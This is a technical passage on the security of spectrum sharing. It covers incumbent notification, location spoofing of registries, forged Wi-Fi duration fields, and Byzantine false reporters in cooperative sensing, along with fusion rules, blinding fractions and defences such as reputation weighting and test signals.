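If the government can notify the system in an emergency, it could in principle do so all the time. *Incumbent Informing Capability (IIC) for Time-Based Spectrum Sharing* (DiFrancisco, Drocella and colleagues, 2021) proposed this for federal users. The proposed system would tell newcomers in near real time when federal systems are operating nearby, and could replace the sensors.

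Part of the band already works by notification. The FCC's *Promoting Investment in the 3550-3700 MHz Band* (2024) describes a military scheduling portal, TARDyS3, through which federal users reserve frequencies at test and training sites and in some coastal areas. The coordinating systems read the reservations and activate the protection areas. This requires a waiver, because the rules otherwise bar those systems from connecting to military systems. The FCC proposed writing the portal into the rules and asked whether to extend it to places such as Alaska and Hawaii.

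As of June 2026, the rules still required sensing and didn't include the portal. In August, the FCC's *Wireless Telecommunications Bureau and Office of Engineering and Technology Announce the Approval* (2026) cleared new sensors for ten protection areas in Alaska. So the US has added notification without replacing sensing. Notification would close the gap at the first link, since the incumbent could authenticate its messages. But the military would have to disclose when and where it uses the band, and protection would depend on somebody remembering to make the reservation.

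### New ways to attack a registry

A registry accepts what its users report. *SLAP* (Darzi and Yavuz, 2025) describes users who give a false location to gain access to an occupied channel, adversaries who impersonate legitimate users, and floods of requests that overwhelm the database. A false location has the same effect as suppressing the primary user's signal, because the database finds no primary user nearby to protect.

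The 3.5 GHz rules address this partly by requiring a device to supply its location when it registers and report changes within 60 seconds. The information must be true and given in good faith, and higher-powered devices need professional installation. These measures should catch mistakes, but they are weaker against operators who want to cheat, like those who disabled radar detection in Wi-Fi equipment.

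Darzi and Yavuz propose checking the location with nearby equipment. Where there is a Wi-Fi access point or cell tower, it estimates the user's distance from signal strength and round-trip time, then signs a proof. Elsewhere, another verified user's device does the checking with a distance-bounding protocol. The checker sends a rapid series of one-bit challenges and times the replies. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within a time $t$ comes from a distance of at most

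$$d = \frac{ct}{2}$$

where $c$ is the speed of light. A round trip of one microsecond limits the distance to about 150 metres. A cheat can add delay and appear farther away but can't appear closer, unless an accomplice nearby holds the necessary keys. The proof is also only as trustworthy as the device that issues it.

To limit floods of requests, they require each requester to solve a time-lock puzzle, a chain of calculations in which each step needs the previous result, so extra computers don't speed up a single puzzle. An adversary with many credentials could still solve many puzzles at once, so the defence depends on limiting how many identities one party can get. Their system also hides users' identities and positions from the database, because a record of where everyone transmits is a privacy risk.

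### Time limits on unproved signals

Designers can also accept that some signals will stay unproved, and limit the effect of each one. Many Wi-Fi transmissions include a duration field, a number that specifies how long other devices should stay silent while an exchange finishes. Devices obey it without checking who sent it, but its largest value is 32,767 microseconds, about a thirtieth of a second, so a forger has to keep transmitting to keep them silent.

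Bellardo and Savage (2003), in *802.11 Denial-of-Service Attacks*, found in simulation that forged durations could block a network, though much of the real equipment they tried was immune because it didn't implement the duration field properly. They proposed that receivers cap the duration according to what could legitimately come next. The cap is just long enough for an acknowledgement if only that can follow, and long enough for the largest data transmission if data may follow. This makes forgers work harder without much affecting honest users, but a persistent forger can still repeat the request. They thought that only authenticating these control messages would solve the problem completely.

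Wi-Fi radar avoidance has the opposite design. Under US rules, a device that detects radar must leave the channel within ten seconds and stay off it for at least 30 minutes. One false detection therefore causes as much silence as about 55,000 duration fields at their maximum value, and whoever caused it doesn't have to keep transmitting.

The closure is long because each return to the channel risks interfering with the radar. A radar beam sweeps around, so a quiet moment doesn't mean that the radar has gone. If the harm from silence is proportional to its length, cutting the closure from 30 minutes to one would divide $D$ by 30. It would also let the device return up to 30 times as often, and it could miss a genuine radar each time. Short limits suit signals that the protected party can easily repeat and the machine can reliably detect. Radar meets neither condition, because its transmissions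 aren't meant for Wi-Fi devices.

The 3.5 GHz rules also limit the effect of a detection. A detection closes particular frequencies in a particular area, and devices can often change channel or reduce power instead of shutting down. When the FCC temporarily enlarges a protection zone, it sends the coordinating systems an expiry date and time with the change. No radio signal picked up by a coastal sensor can trigger the presidential order that silences the whole band.

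## Pooling many sensors' reports, and how many false reporters it can bear

The time limits and local closures in the last section reduce the harm from one false detection. A network can also wait for several sensors to report the same thing before acting, so that an adversary gains nothing by fooling or controlling only one. Cooperative sensing, which radio engineers adopted to cope with weak reception rather than attackers, makes this possible.

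### Why sensors cooperate

A single sensor can miss a primary user because of distance, obstacles (shadowing) or fading, in which copies of the signal arriving by different paths partly cancel each other. A secondary user in a bad spot may receive almost nothing from a television tower, yet transmitting would spoil reception for the tower's viewers next door. Listening for longer may not help because of the SNR wall, but a sensor a few streets away may receive the tower well.

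In the simplest arrangement, each sensor makes its own decision and sends the fusion centre one bit, 1 for busy or 0 for idle. *Collaborative Spectrum Sensing for Opportunistic Access in Fading Environments* uses one-bit reports to minimise communication. Zhang and colleagues also describe networks in which sensors send their measurements, and others with no fusion centre, where neighbours repeatedly exchange and combine their results.

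Suppose ten sensors each detect the primary user only half the time and raise a false alarm 1 percent of the time. If their mistakes are independent and the network yields whenever any of them reports a signal, the network will miss the primary user with a probability of only $0.5^{10}$, or about one in 1,000.

### Counting the reports

That is the OR rule, which *Double Threshold Energy Detection of Cooperative Spectrum Sensing in Cognitive Radio* describes as the conventional way to combine reports. More generally, a network of $n$ sensors can treat the channel as busy when at least $k$ of them report it busy. The OR rule has $k = 1$, a majority rule has $k$ just above $n/2$, and a rule requiring every sensor to agree has $k = n$. Kailkhura, Han and colleagues (2013) show in *Distributed Bayesian Detection with Byzantine Data* that if the sensors are equally good and err independently,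 the rule with the fewest errors always has this form.

A low $k$ produces more false alarms even without attackers. With the ten sensors above, the OR rule raises a false alarm whenever any one of them does, which is about 10 percent of the time. Whether that rate is acceptable depends on how much harm a false alarm does compared with a missed detection.

The likelihood-ratio rule from the first section gives the best $k$. A busy report from one of these sensors is 50 times likelier if the primary user is present than if it is absent (0.5 against 0.01). An idle report is weak evidence of absence because the sensors miss so much, and it is still about half as likely when the user is present (0.5 against 0.99). One busy report and nine idle ones therefore give a ratio of

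$$50 \times \left(\frac{0.5}{0.99}\right)^9 \approx 0.11$$

and two busy reports with eight idle ones give about 10.6. With the channel occupied a fifth of the time, as in the earlier emulation example, the ratio has to exceed 4 if the two errors are equally bad, so the best $k$ is two. If failing to yield is 99 times worse, the ratio only has to exceed about 0.04, and the best $k$ is one. Giving more weight to the primary user's protection has halved the number of sensors a forger needs.

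### How many false reporters an attack takes

The trade-off is easiest to see if honest sensors never make mistakes. When the channel is free, every honest sensor reports it idle, so an adversary who wants to forge the primary user's presence needs $k$ false reports of "busy". When the channel is taken, every honest sensor reports it busy, and an adversary who wants to suppress the signal has to bring the number of busy reports below $k$. That takes $n-k+1$ false reports of "idle". The sum is

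$$k + (n-k+1) = n+1$$

whatever $k$ is, so making one attack harder by one sensor makes the other easier by one. For ten sensors:

| $k$ | False reporters needed to forge presence | False reporters needed to suppress it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (OR rule) | 1 | 10 |
| 5 | 5 | 6 |
| 6 (majority) | 6 | 5 |
| 10 (all must agree) | 10 | 1 |

The OR rule protects the primary user most, because an adversary has to control every sensor to hide that user. It is also the easiest rule to abuse, because one sensor's false report is enough to make other users leave the channel. Kallas reports a published result that, under certain assumptions, even one Byzantine sensor can make fusion fail. The first and last rows of the table are simple cases of this.

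If the sensors are error-free and the fusion centre has no other information, no rule can withstand both forging and suppression by half the sensors. Suppose five of the ten sensors report busy and five report idle. Either the channel is taken and the idle reports are false, or it is free and the busy reports are false. The fusion centre receives the same reports in both cases, so any rule must be wrong in one of them.

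The choice of $k$ can determine which kind of adversary has an easier task. Under the OR rule, a selfish user who wants an idle channel to itself needs only one radio, while someone who wants the network to interfere with the primary user needs all ten. This suits regulators, because licence holders who suffer interference have less reason to share their channels. An attacker can also use the same sensor for both aims at different times.

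Zhang and colleagues note that an attacker has to weigh its gains against the resources it needs and the risk of being identified. Several false reporters who coordinate are more likely to control the decision, but they have to communicate with each other. A higher $k$ makes forging harder only if each additional false reporter is hard to add, which may not be the case in a Sybil attack.

### Honest mistakes help the attacker

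Real sensors make mistakes, so an attack can succeed with fewer false reporters than the table gives. Take ten sensors with a detection rate of 0.9 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1, and let $k = 5$. Without attackers, the network wrongly declares a free channel busy about 0.16 percent of the time. If three of the sensors always report busy, only two of the other seven need to raise false alarms, and the network's false-alarm rate rises to 15 percent. With four such reporters it is 47 percent.

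Suppression also gets easier, but less so at this $k$. Four sensors that always report idle raise the rate of missed detections from about 0.015 percent to 11 percent. Occasional success may be enough for some attackers, particularly competitors for the channel, who gain something from each false alarm.

### The Byzantine model

The name "Byzantine" comes from a puzzle that Lamport and colleagues published in 1982. *Distributed Inference with Byzantine Data* (Vempaty, Tong and Varshney, 2013) retells the puzzle, in which generals camped around a city can communicate only by messenger and must agree on a plan, although some may be traitors. The usual model in radio is narrower. Each Byzantine sensor takes a reading like any other sensor, but may change it before reporting.

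Let $\alpha$ be the share of sensors that are Byzantine. Let $P_{01}$ be the probability that a Byzantine sensor reports idle after a busy reading, and $P_{10}$ the probability that it reports busy after an idle one. Every sensor has detection rate $P_d$ and false-alarm rate $P_f$. The fusion centre has no information about which sensors are Byzantine, so it assigns each report probability $\alpha$ of coming from one.

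When the channel is taken, the probability that a sensor reports it busy is

$$b_1 = P_d + \alpha\left[(1-P_d)P_{10} - P_d P_{01}\right]$$

The first term is what an honest sensor would do. The bracket adds the idle readings that Byzantine sensors turn into busy reports and subtracts the busy readings they hide. When the channel is free, the same reasoning gives

$$b_0 = P_f + \alpha\left[(1-P_f)P_{10} - P_f P_{01}\right]$$

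The reports are useful only because busy reports are more common when the channel is taken. Subtracting the second line from the first shows how much more common:

$$b_1 - b_0 = (P_d - P_f)\left[1 - \alpha(P_{01}+P_{10})\right]$$

If this difference is zero, the fusion centre receives the same mix of reports whether the primary user is present or not. It is then "blind", and can do no better than rely on what it knew beforehand about how often the channel is occupied. Unless the sensors were useless to begin with ($P_d = P_f$), blindness requires

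$$\alpha = \frac{1}{P_{01}+P_{10}}$$

Neither probability can exceed 1, so the blinding fraction, the smallest share that satisfies the equation, is $1/2$, with every Byzantine sensor reversing every reading. If attackers only forge ($P_{10} = 1$ and $P_{01} = 0$), they would need to control every sensor to blind the fusion centre, though they could still cause many false alarms with far fewer.

Rawat, Anand and colleagues (2011), in *Collaborative Spectrum Sensing in the Presence of Byzantine Attacks*, showed that above a certain share of attackers, fusion becomes "completely incapable", and weighting sensors by reputation then doesn't help. Kailkhura and colleagues derived the condition above for networks of any size. The same equation appears in Kailkhura, Han and colleagues (2014), *Asymptotic Analysis of Distributed Bayesian Detection with Byzantine Data*, which covers the case where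 the number of sensors grows without limit.

### An example with 11 sensors

Suppose each sensor has a detection rate of 0.9 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1, and each report is reversed with probability $\alpha$, independently of the others. A sensor then reports "busy" with probability $0.9 - 0.8\alpha$ when the channel is taken and $0.1 + 0.8\alpha$ when it is free. The table gives the probability that a majority of the sensors is right, which is the same whether the channel is taken or free because misses and false alarms are equally likely.

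| $\alpha$ | "Busy" when taken | "Busy" when free | Majority of 11 is right | Majority of 101 is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.9997 | over 0.9999 |
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.993 | over 0.9999 |
| 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.96 | over 0.9999 |
| 0.3 | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.87 | over 0.999 |
| 0.4 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A small network becomes unreliable well before half its sensors are Byzantine. At $\alpha = 0.3$, 11 sensors together do worse than one honest sensor, which is right 90 percent of the time. Below one half, adding sensors can make up for this if the share of Byzantine ones stays the same. At one half, the network is blind, and the operator can only guess, however many sensors there are.

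In the 2014 analysis by Kailkhura and colleagues, the probability of error under the best fusion rule falls exponentially as sensors are added, at a rate that shrinks to zero as the share of false reporters, $\alpha$, rises to the blinding point. An operator who doesn't know $\alpha$ but has an upper bound on it can design the rule for that bound. If the true share is lower, the error falls at least as fast as it would at the bound.

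The example is somewhat pessimistic for a small network, because reversing each report at random sometimes corrupts many of the 11 at once. *Optimum Fusion of Possibly Corrupted Reports for Distributed Detection in Multi-Sensor Networks* (2015) treats this case separately from one where the fusion centre is given the exact number of corrupted sensors. If exactly three of the 11 are Byzantine and reverse every reading, the majority vote is right 97 percent of the time.

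When more than half the sensors are attackers, constant lying becomes less effective against a fusion centre that accounts for it. At $\alpha = 0.6$, a sensor reports "busy" with probability 0.42 when the channel is taken and 0.58 when it is free, so a busy report is evidence that the channel is free. The majority of 11 sensors is right only 29 percent of the time, so a fusion centre that reverses the majority's verdict is right 71 percent of the time. To make the reports uninformative, the attackers would have to lie less often, reversing five readings in six so that $P_{01}+P_{10} = 1/0.6$.

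### The most damaging reports

Attackers with less than half the sensors can't blind the fusion centre, and their most harmful strategy depends on what each side knows. Kailkhura and colleagues give an example in which the sensors have a detection rate of 0.8 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1, and the channel is busy 90 percent of the time. Out of 100 readings, about 27 are idle, and 18 of those are misses. Changing all the idle readings to busy reports would therefore correct about 18 errors and introduce only 9. An attacker that doesn't know the fusion rule and wants as many false reports as possible should report busy readings as idle and leave idle readings unchanged.

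A second example has 11 of the same sensors, 37 percent of them Byzantine, and a channel that is in use 60 percent of the time. Under a fixed majority rule, the paper's formulas give an error rate of about 27 percent if the attackers reverse every report and about 29 percent if they only hide busy readings, so hiding alone is slightly worse for the network.

But hiding alone is much easier to counter because it makes false busy reports rare. A fusion centre that knows about the attack can lower $k$ from six to three and cut its error rate to about 3 percent. Against attackers who reverse everything, its best choice is to lower $k$ to five, and its error rate is still about 26 percent. Kailkhura and colleagues prove that when attackers make up less than half of the sensors, and the fusion centre knows their strategy and chooses the best $k$, reversing every reading is the most damaging strategy.

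*Optimum Fusion of Possibly Corrupted Reports* found that false reporters don't necessarily do the most damage by always reversing their reports. *A Game-Theoretic Framework for Optimum Decision Fusion in the Presence of Byzantines* (2015) treats the two sides as players in a game and finds cases in which false reporters do better by making their reports as uninformative as possible.

Sensors that reverse every reading can do less harm than sensors that report at random, because reversed reports can be decoded by reversing them again. Suppose a fusion centre pools reports from 11 error-free sensors, and its rule allows for exactly six that reverse every reading, without identifying which six. A taken channel always produces five busy reports and a free one always produces six, so the fusion centre is never wrong. If the six report busy or free at random instead, taken and free channels sometimes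 produce the same count. With both states equally likely, the best rule is then wrong about once in 64 decisions.

### Attackers who know the truth

The one-half figure assumes that Byzantine sensors are no better informed than honest ones. In earlier work on the same problem, Marano, Matta and Tong assumed that the attackers know whether the signal is present. In *Distributed Inference with M-ary Quantized Data in the Presence of Byzantine Attacks*, Nadendla, Han and Varshney (2013) call this an extreme case and contrast it with the model of Rawat and colleagues, in which attackers have only their own readings.

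The difference matters most when the sensors are poor. An attacker in the model of Rawat and colleagues who reverses a mistaken reading accidentally reports the truth. An attacker who knows the truth never does this. It reports "idle" whenever the channel is taken and "busy" whenever it is free, so the two mixes of reports become identical when

$$(1-\alpha)P_d = (1-\alpha)P_f + \alpha$$

which rearranges to

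$$\alpha = \frac{P_d - P_f}{1 + P_d - P_f}$$

If honest sensors have a detection rate of 0.9 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1, informed liars can cancel everything the honest sensors contribute when they make up 44 percent of all sensors. With rates of 0.6 and 0.4, they need to make up only 17 percent, or about one sensor in six.

Kailkhura and colleagues object that perfect knowledge is unrealistic, though they accept that it gives a useful bound. Scattered sensors infected by a virus are unlikely to have such knowledge, but an attacker with a receiver near the primary user's transmitter could come close to it, as could a large group of Byzantine sensors that pool their readings before they report. Sensors cooperate because each receives the primary user's signal poorly, so an adversary with better information is a serious possibility.

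### Better radios don't raise the limit

The standard derivation also assumes that reports reach the fusion centre without errors. In *Byzantine Attacks in RIS-Enhanced Cooperative Spectrum Sensing*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2025) drop this assumption. They study moving secondary users whose reports pass through a chain of relays, each of which may flip a bit. Their network also has a reconfigurable intelligent surface, a panel of small reflecting elements that a controller adjusts to direct the primary user's signal towards the sensors. They let detection and false-alarm rates differ between sensors.

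They find that the damage depends mainly on the share of Byzantine sensors and much less on the state of the radio channels, and their simulations support this. The attackers don't need to know the channel conditions. The reports again carry no information once $\alpha(P_{01}+P_{10}) = 1$.

The reason is visible in the earlier formula. If the relays turn an idle report into a busy one with probability $\varepsilon_0$ and a busy report into an idle one with probability $\varepsilon_1$, the difference between the two mixes of reports becomes

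$$(P_d-P_f)\left[1-\alpha(P_{01}+P_{10})\right](1-\varepsilon_0-\varepsilon_1)$$

A reflecting surface can improve the first factor, and better relays can improve the last. Neither affects the middle factor, and if that is zero, the product is zero too. Below the limit, better radios still help, because a larger difference lets the fusion centre reach a given accuracy with fewer sensors.

Their argument that attackers who make up less than half of the sensors should reverse every reading is less general, because they mostly compare strategies that change busy and idle readings equally often. Their review of earlier work also puts the limit for attackers who know the truth at one half. By the formula in the previous subsection, that is correct only if honest sensors never make mistakes.

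### What the limit assumes

The blinding fraction is exact only under its model's assumptions. Kailkhura and colleagues assume that each attacker acts alone on its own reading, that attackers can't alter honest sensors' reports, and that the fusion centre itself is secure. They also assume that all sensors are equally good and that their readings are independent given the state of the channel.

Independence is the most doubtful of these. *Collaborative Spectrum Sensing for Opportunistic Access in Fading Environments* assumes "for simplicity" that fading and shadowing affect each user independently. But sensors behind the same hill will tend to miss the primary user together. If the ten poor sensors from the start of this section always succeeded or failed together, they would miss it half the time instead of once in 1,000, and adding more sensors there wouldn't help. AI models that share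 training data may also make the same mistakes, as a later section discusses.

Shared errors also change how many false reports an attacker needs. Suppose seven of 11 sensors stand behind the hill and all report a taken channel as idle. A majority rule then misses the primary user even though no sensor is falsifying its report ($\alpha = 0$). Placing sensors in different surroundings therefore protects against both bad reception and attackers who would exploit it.

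The model also treats each decision separately and allows only one-bit reports. A fusion centre that keeps records can compare a sensor's reports over time, and more detailed reports can raise the limit above one half. Nadendla and colleagues calculate a blinding fraction of 0.75 for two-bit reports if the attackers know neither the true state nor the sensors' thresholds.

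## Finding and discounting false sensor reports

A fusion centre that can identify which sensors are sending false reports can ignore them or give them less weight. The limits in the last section mostly apply to a fusion centre that assesses each round of reports separately and can't tell one sensor from another. The defences below use additional information, such as the size of each reading, a sensor's past reports, or a signal that the network itself transmitted.

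### Unusual readings

When sensors report measured power instead of a single bit, the fusion centre can calculate a typical value and spread, then drop or discount readings that lie too far from that value. *Secure Cooperative Spectrum Sensing in Cognitive Radio Networks Using Interference Signatures* (Choi and Shin, 2013) describes a scheme of this kind by Kaligineedi and colleagues, which puts less trust in a sensor whose report is extremely high or low.

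The measure of spread matters a lot. A common rule drops any reading more than three standard deviations from the mean, but with only ten sensors it can never drop one. If nine sensors report a power of 1 and the tenth reports a million, the false report inflates the standard deviation as well as the mean, and ends up only 2.85 standard deviations out, which is the furthest any of ten readings can be. Medians are safer because a minority of false reports can't move them arbitrarily far.

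Dishonest sensors that agree on a modest exaggeration may still not stand out, and if they are the majority, the honest sensors look like the outliers. An outlier can also be the most valuable reading. If one sensor has a clear view of a television tower and nine are behind a hill, the outlier is correct, and dropping it causes the missed detection that cooperation should prevent. When each report is a single bit, dropping the outliers from a single round means ignoring the minority.

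### Comparing neighbours and cleaning the data

Comparing nearby sensors is fairer. Hills and buildings affect signals in neighbouring places similarly, so two sensors a few metres apart should usually report similar signal strengths. Choi and Shin describe a scheme by Min, Shin and Hu that groups nearby sensors and flags reports that don't fit this pattern. Shared shadowing makes pooled decisions less reliable, but it helps here because an honest sensor's reading can be predicted from its neighbours' readings. The comparison fails if an adversary controls most of a group. It can also wrongly flag honest sensors where signal strength changes sharply, such as at a street corner.

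Data cleansing looks for false entries in a whole table of readings, with a row for each sensor and a column for each time. In a table without false reports, a few transmitters cause most of the variation, so many sensors' readings rise and fall together. The algorithm separates the table into a part with this simple structure and a set of corrections, choosing the split that needs the fewest corrections. The fusion centre then uses the corrected readings. The method relies on false reports being few and scattered. If many false reports rise and fall together, they resemble another transmitter, and the algorithm may keep them.

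Choi and Shin object that schemes which compare sensors with each other assume honest sensors far outnumber false ones. In a network with only a few sensors, an adversary can easily make false sensors the majority.

### Weighting sensors by their record

Reputation schemes use a sensor's past reports. Chen, Park and Bian proposed the best-known one in 2008, the weighted sequential probability ratio test. Zhu and Seo (2009), in *Enhanced Robust Cooperative Spectrum Sensing in Cognitive Radio*, set out how it works:

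1. Every sensor starts with a credit of zero. After each decision, its credit goes up by one if its report agreed with the decision and down by one if it didn't.
2. The fusion centre converts each sensor's credit $c_i$ into a weight, $w_i = (c_i+g)/(c_{\max}+g)$, where $c_{\max}$ is the highest credit in the network. The weight is zero if $c_i$ is below $-g$. The allowance $g$, which Chen, Park and Bian set at 5, lets an honest sensor survive a short run of mistakes.
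3. For the next decision, the fusion centre polls sensors one at a time in random order. It keeps a running total that starts at 1, and multiplies it by a factor for each report $u_i$:

$$\left(\frac{P(u_i \mid \text{busy})}{P(u_i \mid \text{idle})}\right)^{w_i}$$

4. If the total reaches an upper threshold, the fusion centre declares the channel busy. If it falls to a lower threshold, the channel is idle. Otherwise the fusion centre polls another sensor.

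If sensors have a detection rate of 0.9 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1, a busy report at full weight multiplies the total by 9. With thresholds of 99 and 1/99, which aim for an error rate of about 1 percent in each direction, three such reports in a row are enough to reach the upper threshold. If the highest credit is 45, a sensor with a credit of 20 has a weight of one half, so its busy report multiplies the total by only 3 and five are needed. A sensor with a credit of −3 has a weight of 0.04, and its busy report raises the total by about 9 percent.

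Chen compared eight fusion techniques in simulation and concluded that the weighted test effectively counters false reports. In some simulations 10 percent of the sensors always reported falsely, and in others 100 sensors did.

The test is slow because only the sensor with the highest credit counts in full. Zhu and Seo say it needs four to five times as many reports as the unweighted version. It can also get stuck without reaching a decision. They propose two variants that measure credit against the average instead of the maximum, poll the most trusted sensors first, and let a sensor mark its report as uncertain. In their simulations, the variants needed 40 and 75 percent fewer reports than the original test at comparable error rates.

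A more serious problem is that credit measures agreement with the network's decisions, which may be wrong. Reputation therefore strengthens whichever group of sensors is ahead at the start, accurate or not. If false reporters determine most decisions, they gain credit and accurate sensors lose it. Once wrong decisions outnumber right ones by five, a perfectly accurate sensor has a weight of zero.

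### Judging many decisions together

Kallas and several colleagues have developed methods, collected in Kallas's thesis, that make better use of the record. In *Optimum Fusion of Possibly Corrupted Reports*, the fusion centre waits until it has $T$ rounds of reports and then considers every possible sequence of channel states. For each candidate sequence, it counts the number of rounds $a_i$ in which sensor $i$'s report matches. An honest sensor's report is wrong with probability $\varepsilon$ and a Byzantine sensor's with probability $\delta$. If each sensor is Byzantine with probability $\alpha$, the candidate's score is

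$$\prod_i\left[(1-\alpha)(1-\varepsilon)^{a_i}\varepsilon^{T-a_i}+\alpha(1-\delta)^{a_i}\delta^{T-a_i}\right]$$

and the fusion centre picks the sequence with the highest score. In each bracket, the first term covers the case that the sensor is honest and the second the case that it is Byzantine.

The fusion centre keeps suspicious reports, because consistently reversed readings are still informative. In simulations with 100 sensors, of which 40 to 49 percent reversed every reading, this rule made fewer errors than a majority vote and did better than two schemes that remove suspected sensors.

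In principle, the approach can work even when most sensors are Byzantine. Suppose seven of 11 sensors reverse every reading. Sensors also make unintentional errors, so a single round isn't enough to tell them apart, but over many rounds they separate into two blocs that usually disagree. The fusion centre can then identify the members of each bloc, but not which bloc is honest. If it is also given the exact number of Byzantine sensors, seven, it can trust the smaller bloc.

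The blinding fraction of one half applies to rounds judged separately, so this doesn't contradict it. Here each sensor keeps the same identity and role for the whole window, and the fusion centre has a reason to prefer one bloc. Without that reason, the limit applies again. If $\alpha$ is one half and Byzantine sensors reverse every reading, the formula gives any sequence of busy and idle rounds the same score as the sequence with busy and idle swapped. The fusion centre can work out when the channel changed state but not which state it was in. Knowing the true state in a single round would settle all the others.

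The simulations in *Optimum Fusion* show how much this extra knowledge is worth. The table gives error rates when Byzantine sensors reverse every reading.

| Sensors | Byzantine sensors (average or exact) | Rounds judged together | Error if only the probability is known | Error if the exact number is known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7 | 4 | 31.6% | 3.6% |
| 11 | 5 | 9 | 37.1% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 4 | 10 | 26.6% | 0.1% |
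| 5 | 2 | 15 | 31.9% | 0.9% |

The high error rates arise mostly because, by chance, Byzantine sensors sometimes equal or outnumber honest ones. If each of ten sensors is Byzantine with probability 0.4, the Byzantine sensors will outnumber the honest ones about 17 percent of the time and equal them about 20 percent. A fusion centre that identified the two blocs perfectly, accepted reports from the larger one and guessed when they were equal would be wrong about 27 percent of the time, almost exactly the rate in the table. So the fusion centre is probably identifying the blocs but sometimes accepting reports from the wrong one.

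In all of these simulations, fewer than half the sensors are Byzantine on average. But the problem is symmetrical, so a fusion centre given the exact number of sensors that reverse everything should do as well with six out of ten as with four. With five, it could do no better than guessing.

*Optimum Fusion* also describes an earlier scheme by Vempaty and colleagues that works even when most of the sensors are Byzantine. It compares each sensor's behaviour over time with what an honest sensor would do. For example, if the channel is busy a fifth of the time, an honest sensor with a 0.9 detection rate and a 0.1 false-alarm rate reports busy 26 percent of the time, and one that reverses its readings does so 74 percent of the time. The fusion centre can tell them apart without checking them against the other sensors. But it has to know how often the channel is busy, and the comparison is useless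 if the channel is busy half the time, because both sensors would then report busy equally often. The scheme also needs a very long observation window.

To use the optimum rule, the fusion centre must know how often honest sensors make mistakes, how often Byzantine sensors lie, and either the number of Byzantine sensors or the probability that a sensor is Byzantine. It will rarely know all this in a real network. Byzantine sensors can also make their reports less informative by reversing a random half of their readings. This raised the error rate to between 0.9 and 3.4 percent when the fusion centre knew the exact number of Byzantine sensors and judged at least nine rounds.

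With 20 sensors, nine of them Byzantine, the optimal method has to consider 167,960 possible sets of Byzantine sensors for each candidate sequence. *A Message Passing Approach for Decision Fusion in Adversarial Multi-Sensor Networks* (2017) offers a faster method that comes close to the optimum. In its simulations, with 20 sensors and up to 45 percent of them Byzantine, the Byzantine sensors did less damage when the channel tended to stay in the same state from one round to the next. The fusion centre can use that pattern to identify them. With either method, the joint decision arrives only at the end of the window, and a secondary user may have to vacate the channel long before then.

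### Test signals from a trusted station

A trusted transmitter can provide an outside check on each sensor. In Choi and Shin's scheme, a base station sends a noise-like test signal at a randomly chosen power while the sensors listen for the primary user. The sensors measure only total power, so an attacker falsifying a sensor's report can't tell how much of the reading comes from the test.

Let $S_n$ be the station's power in round $n$, $R_n$ the sensor's report, and $h$ the fraction of the station's power that reaches the sensor. If the primary user doesn't start or stop between two rounds, an honest sensor's reports satisfy

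$$\frac{R_n-R_{n-1}}{S_n-S_{n-1}} = h$$

apart from measurement error. Say the station transmits at powers of 10, 20 and 40, and an honest sensor reports 2, 3 and 5. Both pairs of rounds give 0.1. If the sensor inflates its second report to 5, the pairs give 0.3 and 0.

A real primary user that appears only in the second round would change the ratios in the same way as invented readings do. The station therefore calculates the primary signal strength that would explain the change, and checks whether the same strength explains the changes in other rounds. Invented readings usually don't fit a single strength.

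Choi and Shin tried this on one floor of a university building with five software-controlled radios, which acted as a primary user, a base station and three sensors. Each scenario ran for half an hour. Using 60 consecutive tests, or about a minute of listening, the station caught nearly all reports that a sensor had altered at random by more than about half a decibel. It wrongly rejected about 5 percent of honest reports. When two of the three sensors falsified their reports, the network still detected the primary user more than 80 percent of the time, with false alarms below 11 percent. A majority vote detected the primary user less than 20 percent of the time.

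The station checks each sensor separately, so this test works even when most sensors are dishonest. It misses an error that stays constant throughout the test period. Choi and Shin consider such an error harmless if it is permanent, because it looks like extra noise in the receiver and the station can still see the reading rise when the primary user appears. They also assume that sensors can't exchange information while they listen. The station has to transmit on the channel it is trying to protect, so it may cause some interference itself.

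### Monitoring the sensor's own behaviour

Huertas Celdrán, Sánchez Sánchez and colleagues (2022), in *CyberSpec*, monitored the computers that produce sensor readings instead of the readings themselves. Their software records how a sensor uses its memory, files, processor and network. Models trained on normal operation then flag unusual behaviour as a possible sign of falsification.

The sensors were nine Raspberry Pi computers in ElectroSense, a crowdsourced network that monitors the radio spectrum. After eight days of normal operation, the researchers ran seven kinds of falsification on every sensor, one at a time, each in several variants. A model trained on all nine sensors detected four kinds at least 99 percent of the time. For a fifth kind, the detection rate was 61 percent in the smallest variant and at least 99 percent in the others. The remaining two kinds keep resending a single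 stored reading, and the model caught them only 6 to 32 percent of the time, because the software didn't track when the sensor read from its files.

Even a low error rate can produce many false alarms. Huertas Celdrán and colleagues report that their system recognised normal behaviour 90 to 98 percent of the time. It makes a judgement about once every 50 seconds, so at 95 percent, an unattacked sensor would set off about 86 false alarms a day. The models also performed poorly on sensors outside the training set. The best one flagged 20 to 30 percent of normal behaviour on new sensors of the same type, and about half when trained on fewer than half of the devices.

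An adversary who controls the sensor might also be able to tamper with the monitoring software. The method can't detect primary user emulation, because a sensor that picks up a forged signal is working normally.

Even so, this is the only study in this section that used sensors from a deployed network, and the researchers staged the attacks themselves. Choi and Shin built their testbed for the experiment. The evidence below for reputation weights, joint decisions and schemes without a fusion centre comes from simulations and numerical examples. The joint-decision simulations are particularly favourable to the method because every honest sensor in them has the same known error rate and errs independently of the others.

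### Attackers who adapt

A false reporter can behave well until the network trusts it. A reputation scheme that keeps a longer record is better at identifying persistent liars, but slower to discount a sensor that has just started lying. To respond sooner, the fusion centre can phase out old reports faster, or deduct more credit for a mistake than it adds for a correct report. Harsher penalties also hurt honest sensors. A sensor that is right 90 percent of the time will lose credit on average if the penalty for a mistake is more than nine times the credit for a correct report. The joint calculation has a similar weakness, since it assumes that no sensor switches between honest and false reporting during the window.

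Even if a scheme misses some liars, fear of being caught may deter others. Zhang and colleagues measure an attacker's risk as the probability of being identified multiplied by the punishment. But as Choi and Shin point out, punishing a sensor won't deter an outsider who has taken it over and doesn't care what its owner loses.

Collusion undermines any comparison between sensors, because false reports that agree look like independent confirmation. Too much agreement can be a sign of collusion, since honest sensors make different mistakes, but this sign is unreliable when the sensors share the same surroundings.

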